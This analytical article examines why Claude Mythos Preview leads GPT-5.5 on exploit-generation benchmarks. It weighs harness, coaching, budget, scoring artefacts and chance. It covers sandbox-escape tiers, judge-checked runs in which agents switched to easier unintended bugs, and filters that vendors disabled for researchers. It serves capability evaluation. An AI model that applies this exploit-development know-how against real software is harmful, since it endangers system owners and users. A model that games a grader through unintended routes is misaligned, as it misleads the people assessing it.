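# The gap between the top two AI models on exploit-generation benchmarks, and whether engineering closes it

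## What exploit benchmarks measure and why two models' scores differ

Exploit-generation benchmarks test whether an AI model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The testers give the model a program with a flaw that its maker has since fixed, some information about the flaw and an isolated computer to work on. They then count how many programs the model successfully attacks. In May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected organisations, scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on two new benchmarks, ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

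A lead like that may mean that one model is better at writing exploits, but it can also come from better software around the model, a bigger budget, a quirk of the scoring or luck.

### Finding, triggering and exploiting a flaw

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could misuse. The computer-security glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists more than a dozen definitions of *vulnerability*, and most describe a weakness that someone could exploit or trigger. Exploiting a weakness and triggering it take very different amounts of work.

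Suppose a program reserves space for a 64-character name but never checks the name's length. Someone who notices the missing check has found the vulnerability. Entering a 10,000-character name triggers it, because the extra characters spill into neighbouring memory and crash the program. Exploiting it means arranging the spill so that the program does something it should forbid, such as revealing the contents of a protected file. An exploit is the program or input that achieves this. The top outcome on most of these benchmarks is arbitrary code execution (ACE), in which the attacker runs code of their choice on the target.

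An attacker must both find a bug and exploit it, but a model can be good at one and poor at the other. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a large advance in exploit development but was much less sure about discovery, where earlier models were already strong. It is also easy to confuse triggering a bug with exploiting it. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that an input that triggers a bug shows only that the bug is reachable, not whether an attacker could use it to do harm.

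*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) grades the steps between triggering a bug and fully exploiting it. It tests 16 abilities, grouped into five tiers, on 41 patched bugs in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome and related browsers. From lowest to highest, the tiers are reaching the faulty code, triggering the bug, controlling memory inside the engine's sandbox (a walled-off area meant to contain the damage), accessing memory outside the sandbox, and controlling what the program executes. Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available Anthropic model, reached the faulty code on all 41 bugs, triggered 24, gained some control inside the sandbox on 12, and got outside it on none. A test that counted only crashes would have made the model look like a fairly capable attacker.

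### From puzzles to real software

The early tests borrowed from capture-the-flag competitions, in which players break into small, deliberately flawed systems and submit a hidden string, the flag, as proof. *Cybench* (2024), from Stanford University, collected 40 such tasks. Without hints, the best agents of the time (models working in a loop with tools) solved only tasks that human teams had finished in 11 minutes or less. These puzzles have designed solutions, and the field soon moved to real software. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) assembled 1,507 historical vulnerabilities from 188 projects and required an input that crashes the program before the repair but not after it. The top score was then about 20%. A year later, Epoch AI judged CyberGym essentially saturated, meaning that the best scores were too close to the attainable maximum to separate models.

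A crash shows only that the flaw was triggered, and ExploitBench and ExploitGym both require more. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent an input that already triggers the flaw and counts a success when the agent runs unauthorised code to fetch a flag. It covers 898 flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) has 920 tasks in which agents find a flaw, trigger it and write the repair.

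ExploitBench and ExploitGym use N-days, which are publicly known vulnerabilities that the software's maker has already patched. Such tasks are safer to publish, and graders can use the patched version for comparison. However, a model's training data may have included descriptions of the flaws.

### A score belongs to a whole set-up

A language model only produces text, so it needs a harness (or scaffold) to run a debugger or send an input to the target. The harness is the software that gives the model tools, manages its memory and runs its loop of actions. Model makers sell their own, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, here called vendor CLIs. A model's score also depends on how the test is set up. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of what security agents cost to run, gave agents two tools plus a way to submit answers when it tested them on Cybench. It allowed three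 submissions per challenge and averaged the results of three independent runs. Cybench had 39 challenges by then, one fewer than in 2024.

So it is safer to write a score as S(model, harness, budget), where the budget is the limit on turns, tokens, hours or dollars for each attempt. The harness here includes the prompt and the number of attempts, because it issues the prompt and runs the attempts. Safety filters, the task set and the scoring rule are not variables in S, and they must be the same for both models before one score is subtracted from the other.

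Epoch AI traced part of the public disagreement over Mythos Preview to people reading results from different versions of the model. An early internal checkpoint was very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber abilities, while the version that partner organisations received in April 2026 was much stronger.

Harness effects are hard to correct for because they differ between models. Lee and Brumley ran each model twice, once in a plain harness and once with coaching, meaning automatic messages during the attempt that prompt the model to submit what it has or to continue. Coaching raised the number of bugs on which GPT-5.5 gained control inside the sandbox from 13 to 22 and cut the number for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro from 16 to 8, so a three-bug lead for Gemini became a 14-bug lead for GPT-5.5. Some of Gemini's drop coincided with a rise in technical failures that ended attempts early, so bad advice from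 the coaching doesn't explain all of it.

Any unit used to cap a model's budget favours some models over others. Lee and Brumley allow 300 turns, where a turn is one round of thinking plus one tool call. They argue that a cap in dollars penalises models with high prices, and a cap in hours penalises models whose servers are slow on the day of the test. ExploitGym uses a two-hour limit, under which the average number of model calls per task ranged from 54 for one model to 444 for another. A turn cap also favours some models, because the amount of text per turn varied about threefold between models, and a model that writes more per turn can do more thinking in the same number of turns.

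Extra time and reasoning also help some models much more than others. When Wang and colleagues extended the ExploitGym time limit to six hours, Claude Opus 4.6 nearly stopped making progress after thirty minutes, at roughly 15 exploits, while Mythos Preview was still producing new ones well past the second hour. On CyberGym, Wang and colleagues reported that turning on "thinking", a setting that lets a model reason at length before it acts, raised GPT-5's score from 7.7% to 22.0% but improved Claude Sonnet 4's only slightly. GPT-5's gain was larger than the ten-point lead Claude Sonnet 4 had held over it with the setting off.

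Outside a benchmark, nobody holds the budget fixed. Epoch AI counted high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities from 21 notable organisations and found them 262% above the 2025 baseline in May 2026, just after Mythos Preview had reached its first users. The increase may partly reflect spending rather than a better model, because up to $100 million in usage credits came with Mythos Preview, and earlier models with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws.

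The number of attempts allowed per task can narrow or widen the gap between two models. Suppose model A has a 0.5 probability of solving each task on one try and model B has a 0.3 probability, a gap of 20 points. Best-of-k scoring counts a task as solved if any of k tries succeeds. If the tries are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the expected score is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With k = 8, A scores 99.6% and B scores 94.2%, so the gap shrinks to about five points. On harder tasks, the same rule can widen the gap. If the probabilities are 0.05 and 0.03, the gap grows from two points on one try to twelve over eight. Published results vary in the number of tries they allow, and the benchmarks in Epoch AI's review include scores for 1, 8, 12 and 16 tries.

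Safety filters can reduce a model's score to zero. The ExploitGym results come from special access programmes in which companies switch off their filters for approved researchers. GPT-5.5 scored 120 under these conditions. When Wang and colleagues switched OpenAI's default filters back on, the filters blocked every exploit attempt by GPT-5.5, 88.2% of them before the agent had used any tools.

### Share of the gap closed and residual gap

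Take two models, A ahead and B behind, each in the set-up that produced the published scores. The original gap is the difference:

original gap = S(A, starting harness, starting budget) − S(B, starting harness, starting budget)

Engineers now go to work on B. They write it better tools, tune the prompt and pay for longer attempts. The share of the gap closed is what B gained, as a fraction of the original gap:

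share of the gap closed = [S(B, best harness for B, larger budget) − S(B, starting harness, starting budget)] ÷ original gap

The residual gap is what remains when both models have had that treatment, each in the harness that suits it best and both on the same budget:

residual gap = S(A, best harness for A, larger budget) − S(B, best harness for B, larger budget)

Here is an invented example, on a benchmark of 100 tasks.

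| | Starting set-up | Best engineering |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 75 |
| Model B | 40 | 55 |
| Difference | 20 | 20 |

Engineering gained both A and B 15 tasks, so the gap between them is still 20 and engineering explains none of it. B's gain is 75% of the original gap, but that percentage does not reflect A's gain. If A had risen only from 60 to 62, because its published score already came from a well-tuned set-up, B's percentage would still be 75% but the remaining gap would be 7.

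The share of the gap closed is reported more often because it requires new runs of only one model, and people outside the company that owns A may have no access to A. The residual gap requires work on both models, and it is never quite final, since someone may later write a better harness. It can also shrink because of flaws in the benchmark. If flawed tasks limit the maximum attainable score to 76 and A is already almost there, B narrows the gap mostly because A's score can't rise much further. Epoch AI thinks roughly this happened in spring 2026, when near-saturated benchmarks made GPT-5.5 look about level with Mythos Preview.

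### Four explanations of a lead

A model gap is the difference that remains when both models have equally good harnesses, budgets and prompts. The residual gap is an estimate of it. If a model gap explains a lead, the lead should persist when both models move to another harness, and it should also appear on tasks built by other people. Extra budget should help the trailing model no more than it helps the leader. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview achieved ACE on 18 bugs and GPT-5.5 on none in the same plain harness. This result fits the pattern, but a comparison in one shared harness can test it only in part.

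An engineering gap is the part of the difference that better tooling, prompting, budget or repeated attempts would remove. If the gap is of this kind, giving both models good engineering should help the weaker one more. Its failures should also include attempts that run out of time, lose track or stop early while a promising route is still open. Claude Opus 4.7 may be an example on ExploitGym, where it solved 7 tasks and its predecessor, Opus 4.6, solved 15. Wang and colleagues saw in the records that the newer model often decided early that a flaw was not exploitable, and it spent 14 minutes on the average task, against 67 for the older one. A firmer prompt may not fix this. The coaching on ExploitBench included a message to carry on whenever a model stopped early, and Opus 4.7 stayed at the same 12 bugs inside the sandbox. An early stop may be a habit that the right prompt removes, or the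 model may have run out of ideas. Only a run with the changed prompt can distinguish the two, which is why it is worth using crossed test designs, which put every model through every harness.

A scoring artefact is a lead that the counting rule creates, so regrading the same attempts under another reasonable rule should change it. In *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, Ding and Wu (2026) regraded one complete CyberGym run by GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. CyberGym accepts any input that crashes the old version of a program but not the repaired one, and the two versions may differ by several repairs. In one task, built on the text-layout library HarfBuzz, GLM-5.3 triggered a different bug from the intended one and passed because the repaired version happened to fix both. When Ding and Wu counted only inputs that triggered the intended bug, the score fell from 85.3%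 to 78.8%. They also labelled 22.4% of tasks as having inconsistent materials, such as a description that points to another bug. A language model made most of the judgements about which bug an input had triggered, and these still need independent checking. Ding and Wu regraded only one model, so their results don't show whether the stricter rule would widen or narrow a lead between two. But 6.5 points is more than enough to reorder models that score within a few points of each other.

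The remaining explanation is chance, in which case the lead should vary when somebody repeats the test, and sometimes reverse. Chance affects small benchmarks most. A model with even odds on each of 41 independent tasks would solve between about 14 and 27 of them in 95% of runs. Real results vary less than that, because most models solve some tasks every time and others never, but chance still affects them. On the 18 bugs where Mythos Preview reached ACE, it typically did so in two runs out of three, and Lee and Brumley counted the best of the three. ExploitGym allows one attempt per task, so its results can't show how much any single success depended on luck, though much of the luck averages out over 898 tasks.

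More than one of these causes can contribute to a lead. A remaining gap is evidence about the models only if the scoring rule is sound and the testers have repeated the runs often enough.

### Why release decisions depend on the answer

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations under Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software first. Cheng and colleagues name the model's ability to develop exploits as one of the main reasons for the restriction, and they expected models of that level to be widely available within 6 to 12 months. Such a restriction keeps an ability from attackers only if they cannot build it from models already on sale. If GPT-5.5 with a few weeks of tooling could do what Mythos Preview did at its release, holding Mythos Preview back would have done little to hinder attackers and would have kept a useful tool from most defenders. If the lead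 came from the model itself, the restriction delayed attackers' access to the ability until another company trained a comparable model.

Someone who wants to know whether a public model has reached the level that justified the restriction needs the share of the gap closed, because that level is fixed, however much the restricted model could still improve. The residual gap is a better guide for the company deciding whether to keep restricting its model, since attackers who obtained the model would also improve its tooling.

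## ExploitBench: the same test with and without extra tooling

Lee and Brumley tested GPT-5.5 on the same 41 V8 bugs with and without extra tooling, so we can calculate the gap from real scores. Codex CLI reduced Mythos Preview's 18-bug lead at ACE by one bug. Tooling reduced the lead by far more on the easier tiers, and with both Codex CLI and coaching, GPT-5.5 got past V8's sandbox on ten bugs.

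### How an attempt runs

Lee and Brumley explain on the benchmark's website, *Real exploitation is a ladder*, that they drew the bugs from the V8 security team's record of flaws that people have exploited in hacking contests, for bounties or in real attacks. They left out any bug that an attacker can reach only through software outside V8. These bugs are hard to exploit, and Google pays $10,000 to the first person who submits a working code-execution exploit for such a bug, even when the flaw is already public.

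Each run starts in an isolated container with no internet access. The model gets V8's source code from before the repair, the repair itself, a short description of the bug and ordinary developer tools. It can rebuild and debug V8 freely and submit any number of scripts to the grader. It does not get a separate input that triggers the bug, but many repairs include a test that does so in a basic way, so the lowest tiers partly test whether the model can read the repair.

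The five tiers, from lowest to highest, contain two, three, four, five and two abilities. Lee and Brumley number the tiers from the top, so ACE is in tier 1 and control inside the sandbox is tier 3. A run that achieves ACE ends and scores the full 16.

Grading is automatic and involves no person or language model. To check whether a script triggers the bug, the grader runs it on the vulnerable and repaired versions and compares the results. To check control over memory, the grader places a random number in memory and tests whether the script can read it, or write one of its own. For ACE, the script must make an operating-system call that JavaScript cannot make, using a random string that the grader has just generated. The grader runs these checks three times, each with a different memory layout, and gives credit only if all three succeed. Agents submitted 429 scripts with a hard-coded memory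 address, and none earned credit.

Each model has three runs per bug, and the preprint credits it with everything that any of the three achieved. This best-of-three rule is better for measuring what a model can do at all than how reliably it does it.

Anthropic probably ran the Claude models, including Mythos Preview, on its own computers. Cheng and colleagues say so, as do Lee and Brumley on the website, who add that they audited, reproduced and manually checked the runs Anthropic returned. According to the preprint's ethics appendix, Anthropic supplied only credits and had no part in the measurements, but the website's account is more specific and agrees with Anthropic's. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the outcome, but the automatic grading left it little room to influence the scores. It also had little room to pick favourable runs, because the Claude models ran five times per bug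 and Lee and Brumley counted the runs numbered one to three. Outsiders can check less than Lee and Brumley could, because the published transcripts cover only the public models.

### Why the limit is 300 turns

Lee and Brumley cap turns because time and cost depend on the model's provider as well as on the model. GPT-5.5 needed an average of 155 turns to gain its first ability inside the sandbox, with a standard deviation of 61. This took about two hours on average, but the standard deviation was more than four hours, so a time limit would have cut off some runs that had used no more turns than the others.

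Dollars are also a poor measure of effort. Providers charge less for text they have recently processed and stored. Lee and Brumley got this discount when they sent requests directly to the providers, but not when they used an intermediary service. The direct route halved the cost per bug without changing the scores, so under a dollar cap, the discount would have let a model do twice as much work.

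The amount of work done in a turn also varies. Some models write more per turn, and the prompt in the preprint includes an instruction to make several tool calls in a single response whenever possible. A model that follows this instruction may get more done in 300 turns than one that doesn't.

### The bare model, coaching and Codex CLI

The main set-up uses the same plain harness for every model. It has six tools and a short prompt, and does nothing to manage the model's memory as the run gets longer.

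The second set-up adds automated coaching, which Lee and Brumley call AutoNudge. The harness sends the model three kinds of message. After 50 turns without a submission, it prompts the model to submit whatever it has. Three-quarters of the way through the budget, it sends the number of turns remaining and prompts the model to focus on the best result it can still achieve. If the model stops using its tools early, the harness prompts it to continue.

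The third set-up replaces the plain harness with Codex CLI, which has its own prompt and way of managing a long conversation. Lee and Brumley tried this only with GPT-5.5.

The preprint's results for three of the nine models, as numbers of bugs out of 41, are as follows.

| Model and set-up | Triggered the bug | Control inside the sandbox | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, bare | 37 | 35 | 18 |
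| Mythos Preview, coached | 38 | 37 | 16 |
| GPT-5.5, bare | 27 | 13 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5, coached | 32 | 22 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5, Codex CLI | 31 | 20 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, bare | 23 | 16 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, coached | 11 | 8 | 0 |

At ACE, the original gap is 18 bugs (18 to 0). With Codex CLI, GPT-5.5 gained one bug, which closed 1/18 of the gap, or about 6%. Coaching closed none of it. Even that one gain was small, because a bare run of GPT-5.5 had already achieved 15 of the 16 abilities on the same bug, all but ACE.

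The result is quite different at tier 3, where the original gap is 22 bugs (35 − 13). GPT-5.5 gained nine bugs with coaching, or 41% of the gap, and seven with Codex CLI, or 32%. Someone who judged the models by control inside the sandbox would conclude that simple tooling removes about a third or more of Mythos Preview's lead.

The drop in Mythos Preview's ACE count under coaching, from 18 to 16, is probably chance. It exploited 13 bugs in both set-ups, five only without coaching and three only with it. When it reached ACE on a bug, it typically did so in two runs out of three, so repeating the test with the same harness would also change some of the bugs it exploited.

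Technical failures probably explain much of Gemini's fall from 16 to 8. They roughly tripled under coaching, and the public leaderboard shows no result for the coached Gemini on 11 bugs, whereas the bare model reached the faulty code on 40 of the 41. Reaching that code, by reading the repair and running the faulty lines, is the easiest part of the test, and a reminder to submit seems unlikely to stop a capable model from doing it. At tier 3, coaching added nine bugs for GPT-5.5, three for Kimi K2.6 (from the Chinese company Moonshot AI) and none for Claude Opus 4.7, which is firmer evidence that coaching suits some models better than others.

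### How the public leaderboard differs from the preprint

In the scores that circulated most widely in May, Mythos Preview averaged 9.90 out of 16 and achieved ACE on 21 bugs, while GPT-5.5 averaged 5.51 and achieved ACE on 2. These numbers come from the leaderboard that Lee and Brumley had online by 18 May, and none of them appears in the preprint, which is dated 15 May. The leaderboard also includes a set-up that the preprint leaves out, in which GPT-5.5 runs in Codex CLI and also gets coaching.

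The table lists every GPT-5.5 configuration on the leaderboard and the two for Mythos Preview. The sandbox columns show the number of bugs on which the model reached at least that stage.

| Configuration | Mean score (of 16) | Inside the sandbox | Outside the sandbox | ACE | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, bare | 9.55 | 35 | 22 | 18 | $204 |
| Mythos Preview, coached | 9.90 | 37 | 29 | 16 | $299 |
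| GPT-5.5, bare | 3.76 | 13 | 2 | 0 | $51 |
| GPT-5.5, coached | 4.44 | 22 | 1 | 0 | $67 |
| GPT-5.5, Codex CLI | 4.30 | 20 | 1 | 1 | $10 |
| GPT-5.5, Codex CLI and coached | 5.51 | 32 | 10 | 2 | $25 |

The 21 bugs for Mythos Preview come from its bare and coached runs combined, with six attempts per bug. The 2 bugs for GPT-5.5 come from all four of its configurations, with twelve attempts per bug, so GPT-5.5 had twice as many tries. The leaderboard also places one bare GPT-5.5 run in tier 1 because the model gained control over what the program executed next, but that run did not reach ACE.

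The mean scores average over the runs, so the best-of-three rule doesn't affect them. Coached Mythos Preview has the higher mean despite reaching ACE on two fewer bugs, because it got further on many of the others. The leaderboard also gives percentages, 69% for coached Mythos Preview and 41% for GPT-5.5 in coached Codex CLI, which Epoch AI uses in its chart. The mean scores convert to lower percentages, 62% (9.90/16) and 34% (5.51/16). The leaderboard's percentages probably count everything achieved on each bug in any run, although Epoch AI describes them as averages over runs.

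Codex CLI and coaching together helped GPT-5.5 much more than either alone. Inside the sandbox, they raised its count from 13 to 32, closing 86% of the gap (19 of 22). Outside the sandbox, where neither had raised the count alone, they raised it from 2 to 10, closing 40% of the gap (8 of 20). At ACE, they closed 11% (2 of 18). By mean score, the combination closed 30% of the gap, compared with 12% for coaching alone and 9% for Codex CLI alone.

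The preprint concludes that the benefit of the vendor's harness is "real but small", amounting to one ability on one bug. That is fair for Codex CLI alone, but the leaderboard results suggest it is too low for tooling in general. A plausible explanation for the combined effect is that Codex CLI keeps a long run manageable while coaching stops GPT-5.5 from ending it early, so each would be of limited use without the other. Lee and Brumley haven't tested this explanation. With only three runs per bug, luck may account for some of the rise from one or two bugs to ten, but the rise is too big for luck alone to explain.

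The combination was also fairly consistent on one of the two bugs where GPT-5.5 reached ACE. Its three runs there averaged 15 out of 16, so each scored at least 13. A score of 13 requires getting outside the sandbox, because the three lowest tiers contain only nine abilities.

On the leaderboard, GPT-5.5's best configuration bypassed the sandbox on ten of 41 vulnerabilities (24%), and its other three configurations added no more. That doesn't support what Brumley wrote in his announcement for Bugcrowd, the security company where he is chief AI and science officer, which was that GPT-5.5 had bypassed the sandbox on about half the vulnerabilities.

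Cheng and colleagues stress that GPT-5.5 achieved ACE only with "a proprietary scaffold". This is a reasonable point when comparing the bare models. But anyone can use Codex CLI, and someone misusing GPT-5.5 would have no reason to avoid it. Lee and Brumley treat the vendor CLI as the practical ceiling for a public model, so the last row of the table is the place to start when judging how close that model comes to a restricted one.

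### What the runs cost

Mythos Preview's bare runs cost about four times as much as GPT-5.5's and twenty times as much as GPT-5.5's runs in Codex CLI. Its costs are estimates based on the terms of Project Glasswing, while the costs for public models come from the providers' reports or published prices. Costs depend on the price per word as well as the amount of computing, so a run that costs four times as much may not use four times as much computing.

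On the bugs that Mythos Preview exploited, a run typically cost about $220. The cheapest success overall was GPT-5.5's in Codex CLI, at $17.80. On the same bug, Mythos Preview succeeded in all three bare runs, the cheapest of which cost $42.72.

Total spending, including on failed attempts, was $25,083 for the 18 bugs that bare Mythos Preview exploited, or about $1,390 each. For GPT-5.5 in coached Codex CLI, it was $3,075 for two bugs, or about $1,540 each. The two models look nearly equally efficient by this measure, but the two bugs that GPT-5.5 exploited are probably among the easiest in the set, and spending another $1,540 might not produce a third exploit.

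GPT-5.5 did not score higher when its runs cost more. With coaching, it averaged 4.44 at $67 per run in the plain harness and 5.51 at $25 per run in Codex CLI. The model was the same, so the saving came from the harness.

### Did GPT-5.5 run out of reasoning or budget?

Lee and Brumley argue that the public models stopped where they did because they couldn't work out the next step, however many turns they had. They call this a "reasoning-shape limit". If they are right, the lead is mostly a model gap, and extra turns or dollars would be wasted. The preprint supports the claim with three observations.

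Mythos Preview reached ACE within the same 300 turns, so the limit doesn't make the task impossible. But a weaker model may need more turns, and its failure at 300 doesn't show whether it would succeed at 1,000.

Lee and Brumley also say that each step takes roughly ten times as much effort as the last, which would put the next one beyond any modest increase in budget. Their figures for Mythos Preview show much slower growth. On the bugs it exploited, it gained its first abilities inside the sandbox within about 40 turns, could read and write memory there by turn 60, and reached ACE between turns 110 and 200. The website gives a similar rule for dollars, but the cheapest result at each stage fits it only at the start: $0.32 to trigger a bug, $5 for control inside the sandbox, and $14 to get outside it and reach ACE. (The $14 is an average over three runs, so it is lower than the $17.80 for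 the successful one.) Even if the tenfold rule is right, we would expect a steep rise if budget were the limit, so the rule can't distinguish between the explanations.

The strongest of the three concerns the runs that failed. If turns were the bottleneck, most of these runs should have used all 300, but Lee and Brumley found that they stalled with widely varying numbers of turns left. This is good evidence that the turn limit wasn't the main obstacle. It's weaker evidence for a reasoning limit, because a tendency to stop early would produce the same pattern.

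The leaderboard suggests that stopping early accounts for a good part of it in GPT-5.5's case. Lee and Brumley mention that Codex CLI tends to end runs voluntarily. When they added messages telling the model to continue, with the same limit of 300 turns, the average cost rose from $10 to $25, and the number of bugs on which GPT-5.5 escaped the sandbox rose from one to ten. GPT-5.5 could evidently reason its way past the sandbox on nine bugs where it had previously stopped or failed, so the preprint's claim that public models lack the reasoning to escape the sandbox is too strong for this model.

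The preprint's explanation fits the ACE results better. The same change raised GPT-5.5 from one bug to two, while Mythos Preview reached 18 without any help. In the preprint, public models often gained control inside the sandbox through flaws in how V8 handles WebAssembly (a compact format for running programs in a browser), but never through flaws in the part that compiles JavaScript while it runs. Mythos Preview exploited both kinds. To exploit the JavaScript compiler flaws, a model has to reason about several stages of compilation and their timing. A shortage of turns should not produce such a clean division between kinds of bug, although Lee and Brumley did not publish this breakdown for Codex CLI and coaching together.

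Mythos Preview's transcripts also contain evidence of better reasoning. On one bug from 2023, it produced a reliable exploit where the publicly known ones worked only some of the time. A reminder to keep going doesn't supply the plan it used, which Lee and the writer of an earlier exploit had discussed privately and rejected as too complex.

*New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits*, an article on the AI news site The Decoder, compares the two coached configurations, which cost $36,428 and $3,075 in total, and infers that OpenAI "could close the performance gap by throwing more compute at the problem". Neither OpenAI nor Lee and Brumley made this inference. The article also calls the coaching "occasional human hints", although no human took part, and treats only the uncoached scores as autonomous.

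GPT-5.5 had less money spent on it, by a factor of twelve, but we can't tell from this how it would have performed with a larger budget. That would depend on how the money was spent, and GPT-5.5's runs in the plain harness cost more but were less successful, so extra spending may not help. Nobody has published a run that would settle the question, and the existing data can't rule out a large effect.

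These results leave open whether GPT-5.5 could match Mythos Preview at the same cost. The money spent on Mythos Preview's bare runs would pay for about 24 runs of GPT-5.5 per bug in coached Codex CLI, instead of three. In that configuration, GPT-5.5 failed to reach ACE on 39 bugs, over 117 runs. If its true chance of success were 2.5% per run on each of these bugs, it would still fail all 117 runs about once in 20 times. With 24 independent runs per bug, it would have a 1 − 0.975^24 = 46% chance on each one and would exploit about 18 of the 39, enough to match Mythos Preview's three-run score.

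This is close to the most favourable case the results allow. The true average chance is probably well below 2.5%, and if it is concentrated in a few easier bugs, more runs would help even less. Mythos Preview would also improve with more runs, as it did when six attempts took it from 18 bugs to 21. But the preprint's argument is about turns within a run, and the effect of many more runs remains untested. Neither The Decoder's prediction nor the opposite claim, that extra spending would achieve next to nothing, has been proven.

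Mythos Preview may also know more about these particular bugs, which would give it an advantage other than better reasoning. All 41 bugs were public, and Lee and Brumley had no secret set for comparison. In either set-up, Mythos Preview reached ACE on 14 of the 19 bugs whose official identification numbers date from 2023 or 2024, but on only 4 of the 16 from 2025 or 2026. (The other six have no year in their label.) It may have seen more written about the older bugs in training, or newer versions of V8 may be harder to attack. Mythos Preview still led on the 16 newer bugs, getting outside the sandbox on nine when coached, compared with two for GPT-5.5 in coached Codex CLI.

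### What nobody tried

The results show what share of the gap GPT-5.5 closed with extra tooling, but not how much would remain if both models had it, because Mythos Preview never ran in a vendor CLI. Mythos Preview reached ACE on 18 bugs and GPT-5.5 on 2 at best, a difference of 16. If Claude Code helped Mythos Preview as much as coached Codex CLI helped GPT-5.5, the remaining gap would be larger. If Mythos Preview already gets everything it can from the plain harness, 16 is about right for this level of engineering.

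Lee and Brumley avoided a full comparison of vendor CLIs because each one suits a particular model and most lack controls such as a strict turn limit. They had to modify even Codex CLI to enforce the 300-turn limit and block every action outside the benchmark's own tools. GPT-5.5 might have done better with the unmodified version, which has fewer restrictions.

The coaching was also generic, since every model received the same three kinds of message, with no advice about exploitation or the bug in question. Lee and Brumley describe this set-up as a test of how sensitive the models are to their harness, and do not claim to have found the best coaching for any of them. GPT-5.5's gains from such simple reminders suggest that better ones might help more, though possibly only on the tiers below ACE.

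More importantly, nobody built a harness specifically for this task. A team could let GPT-5.5 carry notes from one run to the next, give it reference material on V8, or have a second copy check its reasoning before it abandons a promising route. In the benchmark, each run starts from scratch, and the benchmark's harness stops any single command after 60 seconds. Off-the-shelf tooling achieved the 1 of 18 and 2 of 18 within days of the benchmark's release, so these results are a lower limit on the share of the gap that engineering could close.

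Some of this can now be tested, because Generality Labs has adapted Lee and Brumley's benchmark to Inspect AI, a general framework for testing models. The adaptation includes ready-made configurations for Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and two other harnesses. The recommended configuration also shortens the conversation automatically when it approaches the model's memory limit, which the original plain harness did not do. Generality Labs published the code without scores, so the crossed comparison is still missing for the two May models, although OpenAI's later models have since closed the lead on ExploitBench itself. The nearest substitute is ExploitGym, which ran each model in its maker's own CLI. Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 120.

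## ExploitGym: Mythos Preview 157, GPT-5.5 120

On ExploitGym, Wang and colleagues ran each model in its maker's own harness, an advantage only GPT-5.5 had on ExploitBench. Mythos Preview exploited 17.5% of the 898 flaws and GPT-5.5 exploited 13.4%. The lead of 37 is very unlikely to be due to luck, but its size depends heavily on the counting method, and the two models didn't work under quite the same conditions.

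### The tasks and the judge

Of the 898 tasks, 520 concern ordinary ("userspace") programs, such as the video tool FFmpeg and the encryption library OpenSSL. Another 185 concern V8, and 193 concern the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Most of the userspace flaws come from the CyberGym collection. The kernel flaws come partly from kernelCTF, a Google programme to which researchers submit working kernel exploits, and partly from an automated system that reports kernel crashes.

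The agent receives the source code, the compiled program, a description of the flaw and the input that triggers it. It doesn't receive the patch, which ExploitBench provides. It works in one container and attacks a copy of the program in another, where the flag is. It gets a single two-hour attempt, during which it can reset the target and try again any number of times.

A captured flag counts as a success only after a judge, also an AI agent, approves it. The judge reads the record of the attempt and decides whether the tested model exploited the intended flaw or captured the flag another way, such as by using an easier bug nearby or copying a published exploit.

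The usual protections are off by default. They include randomised memory addresses, which stop an attacker from predicting where code and data are, and the V8 sandbox, which was very hard to escape on ExploitBench.

Nobody knows how many of the 898 flaws can be exploited, because many have no known exploit. The paper's runs, including some longer ones, solved 239 different tasks in total, so at least that many are solvable. In two hours, Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks, equal to 66% of 239, and GPT-5.5 solved 120, equal to 50%.

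### How the lead changes with the count

| Way of counting | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended flaw exploited, all tasks | 157 | 120 | +37 |
| Ordinary programs (520 tasks) | 107 | 71 | +36 |
| V8 (185 tasks) | 38 | 27 | +11 |
| Linux kernel (193 tasks) | 12 | 22 | −10 |
| All captured flags | 226 | 210 | +16 |
| Intended flaw exploited again with defences on | 45 | 21 | +24 |

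Mythos Preview's lead is proportionally largest with the standard defences on. Wang and colleagues switched them on and reran only the tasks each model had already solved. Mythos Preview solved 45 of its 157 again (29%), and GPT-5.5 solved 21 of its 120 (18%). Neither model retried the tasks it had missed, so both totals are probably a little low.

Much of this difference comes from V8, where Mythos Preview kept 17 of its 38 successes and GPT-5.5 kept 3 of its 27. That agrees with ExploitBench, where the sandbox was always on and GPT-5.5 rarely got past it. It also helps explain why Mythos Preview's lead looks so much smaller on ExploitGym. With the sandbox off, GPT-5.5 can turn many V8 flaws into working exploits without having to escape the sandbox, which is the hardest step for it.

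Counting every captured flag has the opposite effect. The judge found that 69 of Mythos Preview's flags and 90 of GPT-5.5's came through a flaw other than the intended one. In most of these cases, the agent had noticed a more useful bug near the intended one and switched to it. In a few, it decided that the intended flaw was unexploitable and searched the program for another.

Mythos Preview captured 69% of its flags through the intended flaw, compared with 57% for GPT-5.5. If GPT-5.5 had matched that 69% with its 210 flags, it would have had 146 successes and trailed by 11. By this estimate, about 70% of the lead comes from which flaw the models used and about 30% from how many flags they captured. The estimate favors GPT-5.5, because the intended flaw may have been unexploitable on some of the tasks where it used another.

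Wang and colleagues prefer the stricter count for two reasons. First, software often contains several flaws, some easier to exploit than the intended one, and an agent may already know about bugs in old versions. Second, defenders often want to know how serious a particular flaw is. These are good reasons for a benchmark of exploit writing. But an attacker doesn't care which flaw lets them in, so the flag count is more relevant to the decision to restrict Mythos Preview, and the two models are close on that count.

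### Could the lead be luck?

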